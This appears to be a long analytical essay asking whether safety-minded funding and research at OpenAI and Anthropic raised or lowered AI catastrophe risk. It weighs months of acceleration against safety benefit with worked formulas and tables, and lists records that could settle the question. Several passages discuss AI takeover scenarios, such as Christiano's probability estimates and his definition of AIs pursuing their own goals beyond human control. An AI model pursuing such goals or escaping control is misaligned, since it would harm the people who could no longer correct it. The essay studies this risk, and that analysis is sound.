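Tallinn is sure that Anthropic could have raised the money without him, but he accepts that it is fair to judge his policy as well as his act. He describes this as considering policies for a "reference class" of people similar enough to be likely to make the same choice. He noted that his policy had matched those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

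Tallinn linked this to functional decision theory, under which people should, roughly, choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If Ana and Ben think alike, Ana can't assume that Ben would still give money if she refused, because the reasoning that leads her to refuse will lead him to refuse too. She should therefore act as if the whole lab depended on her.

Wei Dai doubts that people are linked in this way. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that a person's reasoning reveals so little about anyone else's that their reference class might contain only copies of themselves in other possible universes. Another participant thought this reasoning could affect only the choices of people who also use it, because everyone else would decide as before. Someone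 else replied that a looser version, in which choices can be partly linked, should still support Tallinn's idea.

Tallinn and Dai are good evidence for Dai's view, because both had worried about AI for years but made opposite choices about Anthropic. Investors who did act alike may simply have had the same friends and advisers.

If that is the explanation, people can change each other's decisions by talking. Suppose Ben has a 5% chance of refusing if he hears nothing from Ana, and a 30% chance if she refuses publicly and explains why. Her public refusal then stops the lab 30% of the time, while a private one, like Dai's, stops it only 5% of the time.

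The policy view also depends on how people describe the policy. Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. If every worried investor followed it, the labs would have at least as much money as before, and safety groups would have more. A critic could describe the same investment as following the rule "help to start companies you are afraid of", which sounds much worse. Comparing the two descriptions requires an estimate of what the investments and donations would do. But the policy view was meant for judging the investment when those effects seemed too small to matter.

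### Harm that no single person makes worse

Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why they are a problem for consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. If no single act makes a difference, consequentialism can't condemn any of the acts, even when their combined results are terrible.

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made things worse for him, since the other's shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

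Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought it was enough to ask what each person had reason to expect from their own act. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to expect that his shot will kill, so he acts wrongly whether or not his shot makes a difference.

The draft describes outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Suppose Ana and Ben are funding a lab that is in fact dangerous. They are in a flat valley, where neither can reach higher ground by refusing to fund the lab alone, but both can if they refuse together. Refusing can't make things worse and might make them better, so each should refuse if there is any chance that the other will too. Parfit adds that this changes if refusing has even a small downside, because someone who refuses alone then ends up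 slightly lower than before.

Tallinn's argument for investing relies on this kind of cost, because refusing would have left him less money for safety work. Suppose a lab adds one percentage point to the risk, and an investor's profits, spent on safety, would remove 0.05 points. Refusing is then better only if it has more than a 5% chance of stopping the lab. To decide, the investor needs an honest estimate of that chance, but not a theory about groups.

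People often round such a chance down to zero. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), a blog post, lists this as one reason people wrongly believe that a group can do harm when no additional act makes any difference. If funders withdraw from a lab one at a time, one withdrawal must eventually end it, and each funder has some chance of making that withdrawal.

But that chance may be tiny. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that considering expected effects doesn't solve the problem, partly because supply chains have buffers, such as spare stock, that can absorb one customer's decision not to buy. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), an earlier post on the same blog as *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, replies that a large enough buffer would make a whole group's refusal useless too. Likewise, if so many others were waiting to fund Anthropic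 that Tallinn's refusal would have been pointless, a boycott by everyone who shared his fears might have been pointless as well. On the policy view, the investors are to blame only if outsiders could easily have replaced one of them but not all of them.

Some people would refuse anyway because they don't want to be part of something harmful. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that this can't be the whole reason. She uses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man only a drop. Someone who thinks a pint is useless won't see why pouring it in counts as taking part in the rescue. If the point is only to show concern, holding up a banner would do just as well. Similarly, an investor could buy a lab's shares and still express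 disapproval by criticising it in public. We can explain why refusing is better only by saying how it could affect what happens, though Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference on its own.

An investor who could have been replaced still helped to create the lab. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, separates causing something from making a difference to whether it happens. If someone shoots a man who was minutes from dying of an earlier attack, the shot causes his death, even though he would have died that evening without it. Tallinn's money likewise helped to create Anthropic, even if another investor would have supplied the same amount. That may be a good reason to hold him partly responsible for the company, but it doesn't change an estimate of the risk.

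Worried investors can also make refusing less of a gamble by each promising to stay out only if enough others promise the same. If too few do, they remain free to invest. Max Tegmark used this method with lab employees for the 2025 statement on superintelligence. It would have suited Anthropic's first round, when Tallinn and Dai both had doubts about the company.

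## How much does faster progress add to the risk, and when does the total change sign?

Safety-minded researchers probably brought AGI forward by a few months, and possibly by a year. Weighing that against the labs' safety work requires an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when powerful AI arrives a month sooner. Some people who fear AI think the increase is well above zero, while others think the early speed-up lowered the risk.

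An earlier arrival adds risk only by taking away time that people would have used to reduce it. Suppose powerful AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. An extra month before it arrives doesn't change that if nobody works during it. But if researchers use the month to fix a flaw in how labs train models, and this lowers the chance to 19.9%, then losing the month would raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points.

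Before 2023, the safety community rarely tried to estimate how much risk faster progress adds, because most members thought trying to slow AI down was hopeless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticized the usual response to the idea of slowing down, which was to say "of course not" and change the subject. It argued that the first guess should be a strong "probably".

### What people would do with another month

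The most obvious use of extra time is safety research. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage won't destroy humanity. AI systems may soon do most of this research, and do it much faster, but they would need time too.

Lawmakers are slow, so a lost month could also mean weaker laws. *The Closing Window* (2026) looks at developments that could leave governments less able to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If powerful AI arrives before they act, they may lose some of that ability as well as a few months of debate. But laws tend to follow events. Politicians took much more interest in AI after ChatGPT, and an extra month in 2019 would probably have produced no legislation.

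Public understanding is similar. Amodei wants more time for society to discuss how to use AI, but people learn about AI largely by seeing what it can do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, and compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People could do much more with extra time in 2026. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that autumn, thinks labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise a lab that slowed down for safety might lose its model to a rival who didn't. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated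 actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. An extra month would cover a sizeable part of that work, whereas in 2018 the labs had little worth stealing.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is a gap between what developers could already build and what they have built. It can come from unspent money, idle chips or ideas that nobody has tried on a large model. In April 2023, for example, the computing power for a leading model's final training run cost about $40 million, while the big technology companies were worth around $1 trillion, so any of them could have spent far more. The larger the overhang, the more suddenly AI can improve once somebody uses it.

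Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. Without it, he wrote, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, similarly worried that if AI were slowed on purpose, chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips, so any computing power that escaped the limits during a slowdown would become more and more potent.

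Conjecture answered that using up an overhang and discovering a new capability are the same thing, because both make AI more capable sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before labs began training models to use it, and Conjecture thought this delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought the delay had hardly slowed progress, because the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it.

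Conjecture also wanted a higher standard of proof for any argument for speed, since people already have money and prestige to gain from finding such arguments. These incentives are a good reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that this one is wrong.

### Early months and late months

Christiano then suggested, as a rough estimate, that if AI looks a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because training staff, making chips and building products also take time. The world would lose a year with weak AI and gain half a year with strong AI. If a year with strong AI is worth twice as much as a year with weak AI, the speed-up does no net harm.

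The table extends his example. It starts with 12 early months lost and measures the result in early months.

| Value of one late month | If people get 6 late months back | If they get 3 back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 early month | 6 lost | 9 lost |
| 2 early months | Break-even | 6 lost |
| 4 early months | 12 gained | Break-even |
| 10 early months | 48 gained | 18 gained |

Late months are probably worth more to safety researchers than early ones. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe would be. An early speed-up also mostly takes away early months. If GPT-3 and every later model come out a month early, researchers still have just as long to study each of them, and the month they lose is one they would have spent with GPT-2. Only work that doesn't depend on the models, such as theory or diplomacy,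 loses a month that isn't tied to GPT-2.

Christiano concluded that faster progress probably went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. He thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful, but said he might well change his mind. By this reckoning, much of what he and Amodei's group did at OpenAI was harmless or even useful, which he had an obvious interest in believing.

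Another participant in the same discussion gave the best reply, which was that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have used it up anyway and if doing it early doesn't attract more money or effort. GPT-3 and ChatGPT attracted a great deal of both, and the extra investment probably eliminated some of the late months that Christiano was counting on.

Events in 2026 also make his numbers look optimistic. He assumed that chips, money and people would limit progress near the end. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Christiano had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it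 "in the very near term". If the last stretch is this fast, the early speed-up hasn't given people much time near the end. But the last stretch might have been faster still if it had started in 2030, with far more chips available.

How much faster progress adds to the risk depends on what alignment research needs. A participant in the argument with Remmelt Ellen about Anthropic described two camps. People who expect to learn by working with real models should want the last stretch of AI development to be slow, and they can accept an early start. People who hope for a theory that doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI should want as many years as possible, whatever models exist in the meantime. The participant belonged to the first camp and thought the second was doomed. Ellen thought neither approach would work.

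In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) applies the first view to a world that can't agree on a global pause. Alexander argues that companies that take alignment seriously should save their lead over less careful rivals and use all of it at the last possible moment, when they can do research with systems on the brink of superintelligence. On this view, one month of research at that point may be worth more than several years of work on the models of 2018.

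It is unclear how close that moment is. In the debate Patel published, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%.

### What Christiano's warning implies about a month

In November 2026 Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

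Speaking as a private citizen on a podcast published a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his estimate of near 50% for AI takeover within three years assumes the labs take no proactive steps.

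The 10% is the chance that a takeover happens during that year. Delaying everything by a month would postpone that danger by a month, but would reduce it only if people used the time well. So we can't divide 10% by 12 and conclude that each month of delay would remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk. The value of a month also depends on how far the risk would fall with more preparation.

People disagree about that even when they agree that the danger is great. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making it very small would take many years. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If 18 months of work would halve it, each month is worth about 1.4 points:

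> 25 points ÷ 18 months ≈ 1.4 points per month

If it would take ten years to bring the risk down to 5%, each month is worth about 0.4 points:

> 45 points ÷ 120 months ≈ 0.4 points per month

Neither Amodei nor Lifland gave these figures. Someone who puts the risk at 2%, and thinks ten more years would halve it, would get less than 0.01 percentage points a month. All three figures are for a month in 2026. If a month in 2018 mattered a tenth as much, the middle figure would fall to 0.04 points.

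### Working the sum

Let *m* be the months of acceleration, *r* the risk added by each month, *c* the risk added by fiercer rivalry, and *b* the risk removed by safety work and influence that nobody else would have supplied. All the risks are in percentage points:

> net change in risk = m × r + c − b

If the answer is positive, the community's support raised the risk. All the values below are illustrations, not estimates.

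An *r* of 0.1 fits the view that ten more years of preparation would lower the risk by 12 points. If *c* is zero, one month of acceleration then adds 0.1 points, and 36 months, the top of Greenblatt's range, add 3.6. To break even, *b* has to be just as large. The table shows the break-even value of *b*, in percentage points, for other values of *m* and *r*.

| Acceleration | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
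| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 36 months | 0.72 | 3.6 | 18 |

Added rivalry raises every figure in the table by the same amount. If *c* is 1 point, the break-even value for three months at an *r* of 0.1 rises from 0.3 to 1.3, and rivalry accounts for more than three quarters of the harm.

Small changes can reverse the answer. Suppose the support removed 1 point of risk and brought AGI forward by three months:

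> r = 0.1, c = 0: 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7
>
> r = 0.1, c = 1: 0.3 + 1 − 1 = +0.3
>
> r = 0.5, c = 0: 1.5 + 0 − 1 = +0.5

If Christiano is right about the years before GPT-3, *r* is zero or negative for that period. With an *r* of −0.05, three months of acceleration would lower the risk by 0.15 points, and the support could have done harm only through rivalry.

Rivalry can easily matter more than speed. In a hypothetical race between two countries, Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction at 50% if the more careful country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. A win by the more careful country lowers the risk by 10 points, as much as 100 months of acceleration adds at an *r* of 0.1. Avoiding the rush lowers it by at least 40 points. Starting one more lab would change the risk by far less than 40 points, but even a twentieth of that, 2 points, is more than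 a year of acceleration adds at the same *r*.

### Breaking even in months

The values of *r* and *b* both depend on how much safety work achieves. The more it achieves, the more harm comes from losing a month of it, and the more valuable the labs' own safety work is. So a critic shouldn't use a high *r* to show that acceleration was terrible and then treat the labs' research as nearly worthless, unless there is some reason to think it is much worse than everyone else's. Likewise, a defender shouldn't credit the labs' research with a large benefit and then assume a low *r*.

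As long as *r* is positive, dividing everything by it turns the test into a comparison of months. The support lowered the risk if:

> b ÷ r > m + c ÷ r

The left-hand side is the benefit of the support, measured in months of the whole world's preparation. If *c* is zero, the value of a month no longer matters, and the support lowered risk if it added more months of preparation than it took away.

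For example, suppose that the labs do a quarter of all the useful preparation, and that without the community's support their part would have come a year later. The support then added three months of preparation. That would just offset three months of acceleration, with nothing left to offset any added rivalry, and it would fall far short of offsetting a year.

Ordinary safety research, which doesn't include training GPT-3, passes this test much more easily than founding a lab does. One participant in the 2023 discussion estimated that the harm such research does by speeding up AI is 1% to 10% of its benefit, and thought the true figure was closer to 1%.

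### A trade that can't be added up

In a forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant, one participant imagined that the grant had made the race 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called this "an amazingly good trade". Someone else said the real speed-up was probably far larger. A critic of the grant guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was so unsure that a decent argument could have reversed the guess.

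They couldn't settle it because the two percentages measure different things. If the race lasts ten years, or 120 months, a speed-up of 0.001% brings the end forward by 0.0012 months, or about 53 minutes. At an *r* of 0.1, that adds 0.00012 points of risk. The 5% is a share of one company's attention, so it can't be subtracted from points of risk. The 5% is also ambiguous. If 10% of OpenAI's staff worked on alignment, 5% more could mean 15% of the staff or 10.5%.

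The missing number is how much risk each extra percentage point of focus removes. Call it *k*:

> net change in risk = 0.0012 × 0.1 − 5 × k

The trade breaks even when *k* is 0.000024 points. Almost anyone who thinks alignment research is useful would put *k* higher than that, so the trade as described is a good one. With a speed-up of 0.1%, or about three and a half days, *k* would have to be 0.0024 to break even. With six months, the low end of Greenblatt's estimate for everyone with similar motives at OpenAI, it would have to be 0.12. Five percentage points of one company's focus would then have to remove 0.6 points of the world's risk, which is much harder to believe.

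### Which input matters most

If the acceleration was a few months and *r* is around 0.1, faster progress added only a few tenths of a point of risk. The sign of the total then depends on whether the extra safety work and influence (*b*) removed more risk than the extra rivalry (*c*) added. If the acceleration was a year, or *r* is 0.5, *b* has to exceed a point just to offset the faster progress, before counting rivalry.

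*b* is the most likely of the four inputs to decide the sign, because it has the widest range. The acceleration is very unlikely to be more than three years, but *b* could be tens of points if research that only these labs would have done stops an AI from taking over, or close to zero if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks. Amodei built his case for Anthropic on a large *b*. He believed the company could make the total risk lower than if it had never existed, but he has not said by how much.

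## What evidence could settle the question?

Private documents could narrow estimates of how much the community's support sped up AI. Comparisons between labs, records of AI progress and experts' estimates could help too, though each has a serious weakness. Good evidence on how much the labs' safety work reduced risk is much scarcer.

### The missing grant review

Open Philanthropy promised to review its $30 million grant to OpenAI informally every year and in depth after three years. The in-depth review was due in 2020, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published it or any of the yearly reviews. It also does not appear to have made OpenAI a second grant.

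A policy change probably explains the missing review. A year after the grant, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) announced that Open Philanthropy no longer planned to do or publish such detailed follow-up. It makes risky grants in the hope that a few will succeed enormously, and it had learned little from tracking each one closely. Staff would talk to grantees about every six months and record "updates, lessons, and impact" internally. Davis doesn't mention OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy may still have reviewed that grant privately.

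This reasoning suits small grants better than the one to OpenAI. According to *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, OpenAI received $30 million of the roughly $40 million that Coefficient Giving gave to work on AI risk in 2017. A donor may learn little from following up one of fifty small, risky grants, but a grant that makes up three quarters of a year's spending on a cause deserves closer study.

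Davis wanted staff to measure impact in numbers where they could. One suggested unit was the percentage-point change in the chance of a global catastrophe over the next 50 years, which is almost exactly the measure needed to judge support for the labs. In the same post, Davis credited $3 million of grants with helping to win cage-free egg pledges from over 200 companies, but said that much or all of this may have been inevitable after the first few pledges.

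Any similar notes on OpenAI would be most useful if they named decisions that Karnofsky changed as a director. The lack of a second grant is weak evidence, because by 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit company and $1 billion from Microsoft, and another $30 million would have bought much less influence.

### Budgets, offers and memos

Musk's lawsuit made public the OpenAI founders' emails, which are good evidence of why they started the company. OpenAI's budget forecasts from 2017 would be more useful for assessing the grant, because they would show how many months of spending OpenAI could already afford. Any notes of talks with other donors would show who else was ready to fund it.

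For Anthropic, the best evidence would be a term sheet, the short document in which an investor offers a sum at a certain price. If an ordinary venture capital firm offered $100 million in early 2021 and the founders turned it down, Tallinn is right that his money was replaceable. A lack of such offers would be harder to interpret, since founders with friendly investors may stop looking for others. Investors who turned Anthropic down before Tallinn committed his money would be better evidence that the company needed him than investors who did so afterwards.

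These papers would show how much difference the money made, but not whether the difference was good.

Google's records may be the most valuable evidence, because the argument over GPT-3 depends on what Google, OpenAI's nearest rival, was about to do. If Google's leaders had approved a model of that size before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, safety-minded researchers at OpenAI can't have sped up AI development by much more than the time Google needed to build it. If the leaders had repeatedly refused, a speed-up of a year or more would be easier to believe. Jeff Dean's proposal to pool Google's computing power is less useful, because he made it after GPT-3 came out.

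### Labs without safety-minded founders

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek became AI developers with little help from people who feared an AI catastrophe. xAI is a less clear case because its founder, Elon Musk, had such fears and had helped start OpenAI. If the community's support made a large difference, the labs it helped should have built large models earlier, released them more cautiously and done more safety work than these four.

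| Lab | First large language model | How it released its early models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | May 2022 | Gave the weights of its largest model to researchers on request |
| Mistral | September 2023 | Let anyone download the weights |
| xAI | November 2023 | Offered a chatbot to paying users, then published the weights |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | Let anyone download the weights |

The dates and Epoch AI's rankings both fit the critics' view that the supported labs led AI development. Epoch AI is a research group that combines many test results into one capability index. All nine models it listed at the frontier, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro a year later, came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But by then both labs had far more money than the community ever gave them, which would explain their lead equally well.

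The release practices fit the defenders' view better. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for months, and neither it nor Anthropic let the public download its leading models in 2023. But a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have withheld its models so that it could sell access to them.

Safety spending is the hardest of the three to compare. Companies don't normally report it separately, and they could disagree about whether to count work such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. An outside auditor could ask each lab how many people and what share of its computing power it devotes to specific tasks, such as looking for hidden aims in models. If Meta did nearly as much as Anthropic for its size, much of the benefit claimed for Anthropic would have come anyway.

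The behavior of these four labs can't show what would have happened without the community's support, because all four were reacting to labs the community had helped. Three released their first models after ChatGPT. Meta released its first six months before ChatGPT, but almost two years after GPT-3. Mistral's founders had also worked at DeepMind and Meta, and brought ideas from there.

When labs copy each other, comparing them can understate a speed-up. Suppose support for OpenAI brought its models forward by 12 months, and its success led other labs to bring theirs forward by nine. Comparing OpenAI with those labs would show a gap of only three months, even though all the labs' models had come at least nine months sooner.

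Before ChatGPT came out, DeepSeek's parent, a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It used them for trading as well as research, so the purchase doesn't prove that it would have built a chatbot. But it is some evidence that a Chinese company would pay for that much computing power without an American example to follow.

### What a break in a trend can show

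The labs have recently begun to publish better measurements of their own progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's record and notes that labs rarely share such data.

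Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next word. The loss depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate", and researchers average the result over a long text:

> loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next word)

A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction. In practice the models predict tokens instead of whole words.

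METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, when the rate suddenly rose to about 0.156 a year. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss as much as 64 months at the old one. Someone who credited the whole change to a researcher hired in January would conclude that one hire had brought AI forward by more than four and a half years.

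The faster rate may have less dramatic explanations. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman described a model from about March as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, the old rate was unusually slow and the new one is partly catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

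Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Capability measures also give conflicting results. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but progress on the fourth, which uses coding tasks where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

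Comparing labs can help narrow down what caused a change in the pace of progress. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, its author noted that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, but at Anthropic only in late 2025. He or she suggested that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic, a strong rival, took about a year to catch up with a major technique.

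METR's own study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found instead that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

Even if nostalgebraist is right, the gap shows only how long Anthropic took to follow OpenAI. To judge the effect of a person or a lab, we need to know how long Anthropic would have taken to find the technique on its own, and no trend can show that without further evidence. OpenAI's record also begins with GPT-3.5 in 2022, after the years when safety-minded researchers probably affected the timing most. OpenAI could extend the record by measuring GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same text.

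Investment figures have a similar weakness. A jump in early 2023 would fit the view that ChatGPT attracted money, but we still wouldn't know whether another company's chatbot would have attracted the same money a few months later.

### Ideas, data and computing power

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that much of the recent rise in AI capabilities came from better algorithms, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders tended to assume. This seems to support the view that the community's researchers mattered more than its money, since researchers develop the algorithms.

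But many people contribute to such progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Anyone could use those methods and data, so this part of the progress did not depend on one lab's secrets. However, the experiment was tiny. Training GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as many operations as training the largest models in the experiment.

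McCandlish's claim also says little about GPT-3, whose advantage over GPT-2 came largely from extra computing power.

Experiments of this kind could still help to estimate the effect of a particular technique. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes estimates that algorithms become about three or four times as efficient each year. Suppose a technique lets a lab reach the same result with two thirds of the computing power, which makes it 1.5 times as efficient:

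> time saved = 12 months × log(1.5) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.4 months

If efficiency grows fourfold each year, the answer is 3.5 months. Either figure is an upper limit on the inventors' contribution, because someone else might have found the technique within that time.

RLHF needs a different test, since its main effect was to make models more pleasant to use. Researchers could take an open model from before ChatGPT and train one copy to imitate good answers and another with RLHF. People who didn't know which was which could use both and say how much they would pay for each. This would avoid the main problem with comparing OpenAI's old models, which is that they may have differed in other ways. It would also test Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF. The experiment couldn't recreate the public's surprise at ChatGPT in 2022.

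### Asking people who were there

In May 2021 researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and several other organisations answered a survey on how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody seems to have published a survey of a similar group on how much the community's support for the labs changed that risk. Existing estimates of how much that support sped up AI development come mostly from individuals arguing in public, who had read each other's figures and often had a position to defend.

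A better survey would ask each person alone before showing them anyone else's answers, and would ask about things they are in a good position to know. An early Anthropic engineer may have no idea whether the company lowered the risk, but probably remembers which other jobs were on offer and whether Tallinn's name made any difference. Answers should be anonymous, since many of these people still work in the field and own shares in the labs.

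Interviewers could also hide the labs' names from some of the experts. They might describe a start-up in early 2021 with eleven people from a leading lab, no product and a plan to raise $100 million, then ask venture capitalists how likely it was to succeed. Venture capitalists will probably recognise Anthropic, so interviewers could also ask about less famous start-ups that succeeded or failed at around the same time. They could then give more weight to the Anthropic estimates of experts who judged those start-ups accurately.

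Hindsight bias is the hardest problem to fix. Because people now know that large language models work, they can easily believe this was obvious in 2018. Forecasts, budgets and hiring plans from that year were written without that knowledge, so they should count for more than people's memories today.

### Inventors and bomb scientists

History suggests that many inventions don't depend on one person, because someone else would have had the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day.

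But a list of shared discoveries leaves out every idea that only one person had. Shared discoveries can also be made years apart. Darwin worked out natural selection about twenty years before Alfred Russel Wallace wrote to him with the same theory. So an inevitable invention can still come years early, and even a few months matter in the argument about the labs.

Researchers at Baidu published similar scaling laws in December 2017, two years before Kaplan and Amodei's group at OpenAI, so the discovery did not depend on OpenAI. But OpenAI, not Baidu, went on to build GPT-3, which suggests that people willing to act on the discovery were harder to replace than people able to make it.

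The scientists behind the atomic bomb are a closer comparison, because some of them helped build a weapon they feared. henryaj compares the safety community with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard at first kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to act only once he feared that Germany would build a bomb. henryaj thinks people worried about AI should have tried secrecy for longer, since it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models.

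Google's internal records from 2018 to 2020 would be better evidence of what Google was about to build than any number of interviews with people at OpenAI who feared it. Similarly, the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb by capturing documents and scientists late in the war, then secretly recording ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. The Americans' memories of why they had joined their own bomb project could not have shown how far the Germans had got.

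Secrecy can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. If OpenAI had stopped publishing in 2019, a rival might have drawn a similar conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because governments at war could keep thousands of people quiet, while AI researchers could take their ideas to another company, as Irving did when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

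### A study that someone could run

A university or an independent institute could combine these kinds of evidence. It would need funding from a donor with no shares in the labs, and it should publish its methods before seeing any documents. Coefficient Giving, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could let the researchers read old records under confidentiality terms like those that evaluators already accept. The companies could remove trade secrets, but an outside referee should check that they removed nothing else.

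The table shows which records to ask for first. A large effect can be good. For example, if the board seat changed important decisions, the grant probably did more good.

| Evidence | Who has it | What would suggest a large effect | What would suggest a small effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes on the OpenAI grant | Coefficient Giving and OpenAI | Karnofsky changed decisions that lasted | He mainly gave advice that OpenAI ignored or didn't need |
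| OpenAI's budgets, 2017–2019 | OpenAI | It would have cancelled important experiments without the grant | Other donors were ready to pay |
| Offers to Anthropic, 2021–2022 | Anthropic and the investors it approached | Only worried investors offered enough | Ordinary investors offered similar sums |
| Plans for language models before GPT-3 | Google | Its leaders had refused to scale up | They had approved a similar model |
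| Other jobs open to early staff | The staff themselves | They would have stayed out of frontier AI | They would have done the same work at another lab |

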